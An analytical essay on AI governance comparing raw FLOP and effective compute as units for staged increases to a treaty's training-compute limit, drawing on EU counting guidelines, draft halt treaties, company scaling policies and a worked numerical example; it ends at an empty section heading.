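# Raw FLOP or effective compute as the measure of steps out of a frontier AI training halt

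## What an escalation step is and what the two units count

Researchers in AI governance have drafted several international agreements to halt the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, until people understand the dangers better. A typical draft caps the computation anyone may use to train one model. If the parties later judge some further development acceptable, they could raise the cap in stages. Each permitted rise is an escalation step.

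Raw FLOP and effective compute are two units for the size of a step. Raw FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a training run. Effective compute multiplies that count by a factor for how well the training method uses those operations. The two measures diverge when developers find better methods, so an agreement that sets a limit in raw FLOP could permit very different models from one that sets the same number in effective compute.

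### Training runs and FLOP

A current AI model is a large set of numbers (its parameters) arranged in a particular structure (its architecture). In a training run, computers pass huge amounts of data through the model and adjust the parameters whenever its output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of research on AI capabilities and risks, divides the work into stages. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model by training it further on selected examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning).

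A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP is a count of these operations. Raw FLOP, or training compute, is the total number that a training run uses, with no adjustment for how well it uses them.

Total FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is the speed of a chip or a data centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) in the same week, a developer would need about 5,300 of these chips running at full speed. The largest training runs likely use more than 10^26 FLOP, over a hundred times as much, according to the *International AI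 Safety Report 2026*. That figure is uncertain because companies publish little about their training.

A treaty's compute threshold can refer to either total FLOP or processing speed, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how such treaties might be enforced. A limit on speed restricts the hardware a party may run without supervision, while a limit on total FLOP restricts the training run itself. An escalation step raises the limit on total FLOP.

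Even a raw FLOP count needs rules for numerical precision and for what belongs to a training run. Chips can do the same calculation with more or fewer digits, and low-precision operations take less computing capacity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counts each run's operations both as performed and as converted to a standard 16-bit format, then uses the higher figure. Its definition of a training run includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and large automated searches for good training settings if those searches update the model's parameters.

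Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known relation between compute and performance is for pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that nobody could keep re-measuring a model that many downstream developers go on adjusting. That position was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and that models built to reason step by step need additional resources in training. A treaty written now that ignored post-training would miss a growing part of model development.

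### Why more compute has tended to give more capable models

Developers judge a language model in pre-training by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute increases, and similar curves appear for the amount of data and the number of parameters. These regularities are called scaling laws. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says they matter because the same curve holds over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can train a few small models and predict how well a very large one will do. The curve also flattens as it falls. Reducing the loss by the same proportion again requires multiplying the compute, so people in the field describe a run as ten times larger than another and seldom give the difference between them.

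Loss matters to a treaty only insofar as it tracks what a model can do. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but they grant that none of these correlations is perfect. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) related compute directly to capabilities. They gathered scores for about 7,000 versions of language models on six tests and estimated, for each level of pre-training FLOP, the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. That score rises with compute and then levels off. At 10^24 FLOP it is about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

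They also found that a curve fitted to older models still described newer ones on four of the six tests, with an error of at most two percentage points in the share of models that fell under the curve. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so the same FLOP gave a better score over time. The agreement on the four tests may not hold through a halt that lasts years, because the main comparisons covered only about three months.

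### Raising the limit in stages

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the most direct account of how such a halt might be relaxed. Finke starts from a limit on the computation that anyone may use to train an AI, much like the one in the MIRI draft, which prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. Finke envisions "a series of gradual increases" to this limit, each made once the parties agree that a certain condition, called a relaxation condition, holds. A termination condition is the special case that ends the agreement permanently. The two aren't sharply distinct, because a limit too high to constrain anyone has the same effect as ending the agreement.

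Finke looked at treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for deciding that the treaty has served its purpose and can end. They mostly regulate early withdrawal by one state. For an AI agreement, Finke considers options including a fixed expiry date, an expert council's judgment that the risk has fallen, a period without serious AI incidents, and the creation of a single global development project. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot accept those conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse.

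A staged exit depends as much on how far the parties raise the limit at each escalation step as on when they raise it, because between steps there is a gate, an evaluation that new models must pass before the next increase. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP. Developers train models up to that size, and evaluators examine them. If the models pass, the parties raise the limit to, say, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the process repeats.

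Permission to train the next models depends on evaluations of existing ones. Those findings carry over if the step to the next models is small, but less so as it grows. Scaling laws make average performance predictable across both small and large steps, but particular skills are less predictable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, and reports that researchers still disagree about how well such jumps can be forecast. Small steps hedge against this uncertainty if their size is measured in a unit that relates to capability.

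### Effective compute

Two training runs can have the same raw FLOP count and still produce models of different quality. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same training compute, because Gopher's developers had used too much of that compute on model size and trained on only a quarter as much data.

Effective compute is an attempt to score them differently. The formula is

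E = C × A

where C is the raw FLOP of the run and A is a conversion factor, the number that expresses how efficient the training method is compared with a fixed reference method. For the reference method itself, A is 1. A run of 10^24 FLOP with a method three times as efficient counts as 3 × 10^24.

To find A, researchers compare how much compute two methods need to reach the same performance. They train models of several sizes with the reference method and plot performance against compute. Then they train one model with the new method and use the curve to find how much compute the reference method would have needed to match it. If the new model took 10^24 FLOP and the reference method would have needed 3 × 10^24, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of three. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) applies this idea to changes ranging from a new architecture to the schedule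 that sets how strongly each round of training adjusts the parameters. Better training data can also produce such gains, and algorithmic efficiency in its broad sense includes them.

A therefore has no meaning on its own. Heim and Koessler stress that effective compute is relative, so a claim such as "four times the effective compute" is complete only with a reference model and a measure of performance, such as GPT-4 and its loss on unseen text. A different measure may give a different factor for the same pair of runs.

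*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates two trends that make advanced AI easier to build, the falling price of a FLOP and the rising performance per FLOP. Only the second changes A. Cheaper chips let more organisations afford a run of a given size, which may worry a government for other reasons, but they leave C and A for that run unchanged.

In recent models, the two terms of the formula have moved in opposite directions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the company's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, including one of doctoral-level science questions, although OpenAI likely used less compute to train it. GPT-5 was therefore probably a step down in raw FLOP. Part of its advantage may come from the extra reasoning it does when someone uses it, which neither C nor a factor based on pre-training loss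 would capture.

### The problem, and the answers on offer

A limit on C does not limit A. Finke accepts that a compute cap will not pause AI development, even if it sits below what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms will keep improving. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want a global "pause button" for large training runs, and they also expect innovation to make any fixed threshold outdated before long. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen, ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. During a halt, these gains can accumulate unused. Suppose the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP while researchers find methods that together make training ten times as efficient, but nobody tries them in a run at the limit. The parties then double the limit, which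 looks like a cautious step. The first run to use both the new allowance and the new methods has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP against the reference method, twenty times what the evaluators saw at the last gate.

States have four main ways to respond. They could keep counting raw FLOP, accept that the measure is crude, and leave a margin for what it misses. They could write effective compute into the agreement, so that a more efficient method uses up part of the allowance. They could freeze the permitted training methods and then count FLOP, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues intend with their list of approved techniques. Or they could define each step by what the resulting models can do. Finke finds this last approach attractive in principle because it needs no proxy for risk, but too hard to specify for now.

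The choice among them depends on five disputed points. The first is the size of the hidden gains, since a margin that is ample at threefold a year is useless at sixtyfold. The second is whether a single number can express those gains, given that some techniques help large runs more than small ones, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* emphasises. The third is whether efficiency would keep improving during a halt. Researchers need computing power to develop new methods, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting it may slow them down. The fourth is verification, because inspectors can estimate raw FLOP from chip use, but the conversion factor depends on code and data that developers guard closely. The fifth is who would set and revise that factor. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission adjust the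 Act's compute thresholds as algorithms improve, but rival states would have to agree on who holds such a power over all of them.

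## The case for counting raw FLOP

Supporters of raw FLOP concede that it is a poor measure of what a model can do. They defend it because a limit has to work before a training run starts, and between parties who do not trust each other. They argue that units that track capability more closely fail one of these requirements. Heim and Koessler give the fullest version of the argument, but they were writing about domestic regulation, where crossing a compute threshold brings duties such as reporting and testing, so not all of their reasoning carries over to a treaty limit that forbids a run outright.

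### How raw FLOP and effective compute compare

Heim and Koessler judge a metric by six features. It should track risk, be easy to measure and be hard to circumvent. Regulators should know its value before training begins. Outsiders should be able to verify it without seeing trade secrets. It should also rise with the cost of development, so that the burden falls on rich companies rather than start-ups and universities. They rate eleven metrics on these features and on how often a threshold in each would need updating, and they call the ranking a first pass. Their ratings for raw FLOP, effective compute and capability evaluations (tests of what a trained model can do) are below.

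| | Raw FLOP | Effective compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Medium | Low to medium |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No |
| Externally verifiable | High | Medium | Medium |
| Correlation with cost | High | Medium to high | Medium to high |
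| Updates required | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |

Effective compute does better than raw FLOP on risk and on updates, but it tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it. If researchers derive the conversion factor from loss, effective compute is about as remote from real dangers as raw FLOP, and this is harder to see. A benchmark of practical skills is more closely related to risk, but its scores can rise suddenly and developers can manipulate them.

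Effective compute has a more solid advantage on updates. Somebody has to keep revising a raw FLOP threshold as methods improve, whereas effective compute already includes the improvement. These revisions are a chore for a domestic regulator, but rival states would have to reopen a treaty to make them.

Raw FLOP does better on the other five rows. A developer can calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of data, or from records of chip use. For effective compute, researchers have not agreed which performance measure to use, when in a model's life to apply it, or whether to let the model reason step by step during the test. Raw FLOP is also harder to evade, because a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same method gets a worse model. With effective compute, a developer could train a model to do badly on the chosen test and keep its real skills. Companies plan expensive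 runs carefully and know the FLOP in advance, but they learn the effective compute only after training and testing the model. For verification, a cloud company can report chip use without seeing any code, while a conversion factor to effective compute would reveal something about the developer's methods.

These rows do not matter equally for an escalation step. A treaty about dangerous models has little reason to spare small developers, so the row on cost hardly matters. Knowing the number before training matters a great deal, because developers have to know from the limit whether they may start a run at all. The high rating on circumvention matters less than it seems to. Heim and Koessler treat better algorithms as natural progress and so do not count them as evasion, which makes sense for a regulator looking for cheating, but parties to a halt would face the same stronger model whether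 it came from natural progress or evasion. The rating on verification describes what outsiders could do, but so far nobody has built the means to do it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the European, American and British approaches have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute yet, though they called it highly promising and suggested that a standardised version could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. They thought companies could already use it to decide when a model in training is due for a safety check, because companies have the data to calculate it. Their advice to regulators depends heavily on the lack of a standard method. Better research could produce one, but a model would still have to be trained before its performance could be measured.

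### What the count has to include

Raw FLOP is easy to measure only once the parties agree what to count. The newest official rules for counting it are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They support the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they are detailed enough to show the choices treaty drafters would face.

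The European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip and U the share of that speed achieved in practice. An image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second running at half speed, comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The other method starts from the model. For a large language model of the usual kind,

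C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (fragments of words) in training. The six is made up of two operations per parameter and token when the model processes the text, and four more when the computer works backwards to correct the parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. In a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both figures and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product).

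The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim's position moved in the same direction. His 2024 rule counted only pre-training compute, but a year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, adopted a presumption that every computation directly contributing to updates of the final model's parameters counts. One reason was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developers spent about 20% of its compute on post-training. The group admitted that it would probably not have foreseen this shift toward post-training a year earlier.

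How to count synthetic data, meaning training data that AI models generate, is harder to settle. The Commission counts all the compute used to generate it, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. It exempts synthetic data that anyone can download, because developers may not be able to tell it from other public data. Erben and colleagues would also exempt any synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, although they note that the AI Act lists generating synthetic data as part of training.

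A narrow rule could miss most of the computation used to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP searching for each move and about 10^11 FLOP learning from it, so over 99% of the computation went into producing training material. They would count the search because the games depended on the program's state at the time and would have been of little use for training another program. Treaty drafters have good reason to do the same, since language models trained with reinforcement learning also learn from their own attempts, and generating those attempts can take a lot of computation.

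Distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", raises a similar question. The Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train the teacher. This is reasonable in a domestic scheme, where the teacher is itself subject to the rules, but riskier in a halt. Under the MIRI draft, people may keep using models trained before the agreement, including those far above the limit. A student trained on the answers of a 10^26 FLOP teacher could gain some of the teacher's capability, while only the student's own training run would be counted. A treaty could forbid such training, or add the teacher's compute to the student's, which would immediately put the student over the limit.

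Further training of an old model also needs its own rule. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* explains that the EU treats a modified model as new if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A 10^26 FLOP model could therefore receive more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP of extra training without counting as new. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, over 300 times lower. A relative test suits a regulator deciding which company is responsible for a model, but it would leave a large loophole in a halt.

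The number format matters because chips perform roughly twice as many operations per second each time developers halve the number of digits. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. Erben and colleagues support this by noting that, at the same FLOP count, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only slightly better than one trained in 16-bit. The rule works less well at very low precision. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with one-bit arithmetic. Erben and colleagues would count the operations such a model actually performs and, judging by energy use, estimate that the six in the formula could fall to about 0.16. If such models trained as well as ordinary ones, that rule would let a developer fit some 38 times as much training under the same limit. As a partial safeguard, Heim and Koessler propose writing "operations" into the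 law instead of "floating-point operations", so that a change of arithmetic does not take a run outside the rule.

The Commission does not count compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. This exemption matters for the choice of unit because a raw FLOP count already leaves out an efficiency gain when a developer uses it, and the exemption also leaves out the compute used to find it. During a halt, a laboratory could run thousands of small experiments, and none of that compute would appear in the count for its next large run.

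### Smaller steps and a safety margin

A supporter of raw FLOP can allow for hidden gains without changing the unit, for example by taking smaller steps. Suppose the parties multiply the raw limit by s, and training methods have improved by a factor of g since the last run that evaluators examined. Effective compute then grows by a factor of s × g. If the parties want each new model to use at most four times the effective compute of the last one, and they believe methods have improved at most twofold, they can double the limit. If methods may have improved tenfold, s is 0.4, and they would have to lower the limit by 60% before anyone trained at it again.

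Small steps are also hard to measure. A 30% increase is no larger than the error that the EU allows in a single estimate, and Erben and colleagues report that hardware-based and model-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. These errors hardly matter to the EU, because compute thresholds in domestic law are set at powers of ten. Parties moving in steps of 1.3x or 1.5x would need much stricter accounting rules than the Commission's.

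A raw FLOP limit can also be set far below the level that people fear, as MIRI openly does. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP is below what some near-frontier models had already used, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. MIRI would have preferred a limit on capabilities, but capabilities can't be observed until a model exists, and by then it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake.

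This argument is strong, because a low limit protects against every kind of ignorance, including ignorance about efficiency, but the margin shrinks as methods improve. The largest runs today probably exceed 10^26 FLOP, so a limit of 10^24 leaves a margin of about a hundredfold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, better methods use up that margin in a little over four years. At sixtyfold a year, the highest estimate in *The Closing Window*, they use it up in just over one year. Calling the margin ample therefore requires a guess about efficiency, which counting raw FLOP was supposed to make unnecessary.

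MIRI acknowledges that better algorithms weaken a fixed FLOP limit. It describes its own limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, which it expects to be in one or two years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the same FLOP would achieve three to nine times as much by then. To stop further gains from weakening the limit, MIRI adds controls on research and a list of permitted algorithms.

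Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer for a narrower purpose. They propose that regulators leave room of about a factor of ten for future post-training techniques. They also report estimates that existing techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a tenfold buffer would be too small if future techniques turned out to be as useful as the best existing ones. They doubt that post-training will let a model skip several generations of scaling, but they wrote before reasoning models became widespread.

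Even so, setting a margin takes less information than calculating a conversion factor. To choose a step in raw FLOP, the parties need only one upper bound on g for the whole field, which can be crude if it is high enough, whereas counting effective compute requires a value of A for each developer's method. If the models at one gate turn out much stronger than the raw increase would explain, the parties can assume a larger g and make the next step smaller, though the stronger models will already exist.

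### Hooker's objection and the first filter

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questions whether training compute is a sound proxy for risk. According to Heim and Koessler, she argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, so a threshold may soon become obsolete. They partly agree, and call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

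Later evidence supports her on specific skills. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters raised its score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original training compute. They also say that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. This matters because the dangers that worry governments often depend on one skill.

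Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker expects too much of the threshold, which should serve only as an easy first test to pick out the few models worth examining. Evaluations of those models then determine which safeguards they need. Regulators in other fields also work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it fully assesses the ecological risk. The AI Act follows the same pattern. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold, so mistakes in either direction can be corrected.

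This is a good defence of the AI Act, but it only partly fits a halt. Heim and Koessler hold that the cruder the metric, the cheaper and less final the requirements attached to it should be, and a ban on training is about as final as a requirement can be. They accept firmer rules where a threshold affects only a handful of rich actors, but MIRI estimates that a run at its limit costs around a million dollars, which a great many organisations could afford. A dangerous model missed by a filter in domestic law also escapes only some scrutiny for a time, whereas a treaty limit set too high could let developers lawfully create what the halt was meant to prevent.

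A staged exit contains something like the two-part scheme that Heim and Koessler describe, since the FLOP limit determines which models developers may train and the gate determines whether they may go further. This is safe only if every model under the limit is safe enough to train and test, and only the margin assures that.

Heim and Koessler also expect the link between compute and risk to loosen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. That is a fair expectation while companies keep training at the frontier and evaluators see each new generation of models. But if nobody trains at the limit during a halt, the first run afterward could bring several years of improvement at once. Supporters of raw FLOP therefore have a reason to favor letting some developers keep training at the limit throughout the halt, so that evaluators can test the gains one model at a time.

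Erben and colleagues make a still narrower case for raw FLOP. They recommend compute thresholds for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models of the day, but advise against using them to track a particular level of capability over time, because efficiency gains make that increasingly difficult. They would therefore raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Ranking models needs no conversion factor as long as the frontier keeps moving. But parties leaving a halt need to know how far the next model will be from the last one they tested, and a ranking does not measure that distance.

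## The case for counting effective compute

Effective compute is meant to measure how far the next model is beyond the last one that evaluators tested. The argument for using it is that an escalation step should raise capability by the same amount whether a developer uses more chips or better algorithms. If the parties double the limit, the next models should perform about as well as the last approved model would have with twice the training compute.

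Under such a rule, a developer divides the limit by its own conversion factor to get its raw allowance. Suppose the last approved model used the reference method and 10^24 FLOP, and the parties raise the limit to 2 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. A developer that still uses the reference method may train with 2 × 10^24 raw FLOP. A developer whose method is ten times as efficient may train with 2 × 10^23, a fifth of what the last model used. If the same limit applied to raw FLOP, that developer could take a twentyfold step in effective compute.

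Counting effective compute would also change what a laboratory gains from research during a halt. Under a raw limit, every improvement in method produces a stronger model as soon as the limit rises, so laboratories have a reason to save up improvements and wait. The same improvements would make the permitted run cheaper under an effective limit, but they would not make the model stronger. The drawback is that laboratories would have a reason to hide their improvements. A laboratory that reported a conversion factor of 3 when the true factor was 6 would get twice the effective compute it was allowed. Under a raw limit, understating its efficiency would not increase its allowance.

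Heim and Koessler raise a different doubt, that equal performance does not mean equal danger. A given model may do less harm in five years if society has learned to defend itself, or more harm if attackers benefit more than defenders. They therefore treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a compute threshold needs to fall. This is a fair point about how big a step should be, but not a reason to reject effective compute as the unit. Parties that think society has adapted can choose a larger step, and they can do so more deliberately if they know its size.

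### How AI companies have used the unit

The best-documented practical use of effective compute is in the safety policies of three AI companies, where it helped set how often the companies would test their models. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through a training run. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute that a model would have needed without any improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to estimate this by tracking how capabilities scale, for example through loss on test data.

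Anthropic also wanted a buffer, so its tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the level that worried the company. A model that fell just short of setting off the warning could grow at most fourfold before the next tests, which would leave it at least a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. That margin let the company keep training while the evaluations ran. If a test gave a warning and the necessary safeguards were not in place, Anthropic would pause training.

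OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval, requiring evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a "major algorithmic breakthrough". The second trigger is a sensible precaution, since a breakthrough may matter before anyone has measured its effect.

In 2024, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* set the longest interval of the three. Google was "aiming to" evaluate its models every 6x in effective compute, and it designed its warning tests so that a model would trigger them before it came within 6x of a critical capability. It described effective compute as a measure that combines model size, data, compute and algorithmic progress using scaling laws, and estimated that 6x corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The upper figure follows from the compute formula for language models. If a developer scales the model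 and its training data by the same factor, compute grows with the square of the model's size, and the square root of six is about 2.45.

These figures may not be comparable, because Anthropic and Google described the unit differently, and a 4x increase by one company's method might not be 4x by the other's. Both companies also promised tests every three months, whatever the compute, to catch gains from fine-tuning and, in Anthropic's case, better tools. A treaty that counted effective compute would probably need similar tests, because a model can improve after its training run without using up any of the allowance.

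All three companies have since replaced these documents. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but raised the maximum time between tests from three months to six, because the shorter period had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because it had concluded that the science of evaluations was too immature to set a precise size for one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no testing interval in effective compute. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

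The Anthropic policy still uses effective compute to measure the pace of AI progress. One of its danger signs is a doubling of that pace that the company can plausibly attribute to AI doing the research. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling that pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81x scaleup.

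Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now calls for a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, Google checks after post-training whether capabilities have changed materially, using evidence such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. The passage on when to assess gives no multiple of effective compute. OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, and according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the current version does not depend on specific compute thresholds in law.

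The company policies are only a weak precedent for a treaty. The multiples set the intervals between one firm's own tests and did not bar anyone from training a model. If a company's estimate of its own conversion factor is somewhat wrong, a test comes late and the buffer covers the delay. In a treaty, the same error would let one state train a model that its rivals thought they had ruled out.

The policies are still useful as a record of professional judgment about how much effective compute can grow before a model needs new tests. In 2023 and 2024 the companies put that growth between 2x and 6x, and Anthropic thought that more dangerous models might call for tests every 2x. For drafters, the low end of that range would be a reasonable first guess at the size of an escalation step.

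### Adjusting a limit as economists adjust for inflation

No published proposal for a halt appears to define its escalation steps in effective compute. The closest public ideas come from discussions about slowing AI development. One informal online proposal sets a target for growth in the compute of the largest training runs of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58%.

The target lets raw FLOP grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.58 times, and doesn't count gains in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows by 1.58 × 3, or about 4.7 times a year. To hold the growth of effective compute to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the raw limit would have to fall by about 47% a year.

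People who discussed the proposal online suggested ways to deal with this. One was to cap the yearly rise in the average score on a basket of leading benchmarks, since that score would reflect better algorithms and fine-tuning as well as extra FLOP. Another was to keep limiting FLOP but adjust the limit using the basket, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. Heim and Koessler similarly suggest that "a nominal basket of benchmarks" could be one way to standardize effective compute.

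The version that adjusts a FLOP limit is better, because percentage increases in a benchmark score are hard to compare. A rise from 50 to 55 points and a rise from 90 to 99 are both 10% increases, but they may take very different amounts of progress. With the inflation method, statisticians would fix a set of scores and record each year how much compute developers need to reach them. If that amount falls to a third, each FLOP achieves three times as much, and the raw limit falls to a third. The correction runs in the opposite direction from one for inflation, because a dollar buys less every year.

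As with an inflation index, the result depends on which tests are included and how they are weighted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new methods cut the compute needed on three tests by factors of 2, 3 and 6. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 3.3. If the last test measures hacking skill and the parties give it half the weight, the mean rises to 3.8 and the limit on raw compute has to fall further.

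One person discussing the basket pointed out that it would encourage developers to move into kinds of problem it does not cover. The suggested remedy was to add each new field at a low starting score and let it rise at the same percentage rate as the others, which would help only once somebody noticed the new field. The same person assumed that researchers would have little reason to cheat because journals could refuse papers that reported too large a gain, but a company can train or sell a model without a journal's permission.

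### Estimating the conversion factor for one run

A limit on effective compute is of little use if the parties learn how much a run used only after it ends. They can forecast the amount by comparing the old and new methods on small models before the run. The example below, in which all numbers are invented, continues the case where the last approved model was trained with the reference method on 10^24 FLOP and the new limit is 2 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute.

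The parties start by fixing the reference method and the metric. The method has to be written down in full, including the architecture, data and training settings, or nobody can repeat it later. The example uses loss on unseen text as the metric because benchmark scores can jump, which makes it hard to fit a curve through a few points.

The developer then trains small models in pairs, one with each method, at several sizes.

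| Raw FLOP per run | Loss, reference method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| 10^21 | 3.60 | 3.42 |
| 10^22 | 3.24 | 3.08 |

The six runs use about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP in total, or roughly 2% of what the last approved model took.

Next, the developer fits a curve to each column. In both, the loss falls by about 10% whenever compute grows tenfold. If n is the number of tenfold increases beyond 10^22 FLOP, the curves are

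reference method: loss = 3.24 × 0.9^n

new method: loss = 3.08 × 0.9^n

The new method reaches a loss of 3.08 with 10^22 FLOP. To find how much compute the reference method would need for the same loss, the developer sets 3.24 × 0.9^n equal to 3.08, which gives n ≈ 0.48. Since 10^0.48 is about 3, the reference method needs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and A is about 3. The smaller pairs give almost the same value of A.

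Finally, the developer extrapolates to full size. Because the two curves are parallel, A should still be 3 for a much larger run, so the developer may use 2 × 10^24 / 3, or about 6.7 × 10^23 raw FLOP. The extrapolation covers a factor of 67 in compute and would be wrong for scale-dependent methods, whose advantage grows with the size of the run.

The forecast is also very sensitive to small errors. If the largest run with the new method had reached a loss of 3.05 instead of 3.08, the reference method would need about 3.75 × 10^22 FLOP to match it, so A would be 3.75 and the developer's allowance would shrink to 5.3 × 10^23. The curve is so flat that this 1% change in loss moves the conversion factor by 25%. Differences in tuning can change the loss by that much, and a developer who wanted a low factor could tune the new method badly on purpose. Inspectors would need access to both runs in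 each pair to notice this.

Loss also leaves out most of what post-training adds. The parties could run a second set of pairs, post-train every model in it, and then test the models' practical skills.

After the run, evaluators can check the forecast against the model's loss. On the reference curve, an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to a loss of 2.62, and 2 × 10^24 to 2.54. If the finished model has a loss of 2.50, its effective compute is about 2.9 × 10^24, so the step was nearly threefold instead of the forecast doubling. The parties can only correct for this at the next step, as under a raw limit.

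Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of a model's performance still highly unreliable. Anthropic took a similar view in 2023, when it planned to forecast each model's capabilities before training but did not treat the forecasts as hard commitments. A treaty would have to be stricter, because the forecast would determine how much compute a developer could lawfully use. Setting the allowance from the high end of the plausible range for A would be safer.

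The reference method will also become outdated, and after several steps nobody will want to train models with it. The parties will then have to compare each new method with the one before it and multiply the results. If the second method is three times as efficient as the first, and the third is twice as efficient as the second, the third has a factor of 6 relative to the first. Errors multiply too. If each comparison understates the factor by a fifth, four comparisons leave the overall factor at about 41% of its true value, so a developer could use almost two and a half times the effective compute the parties intended.

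### Measured, forecast and scheduled factors

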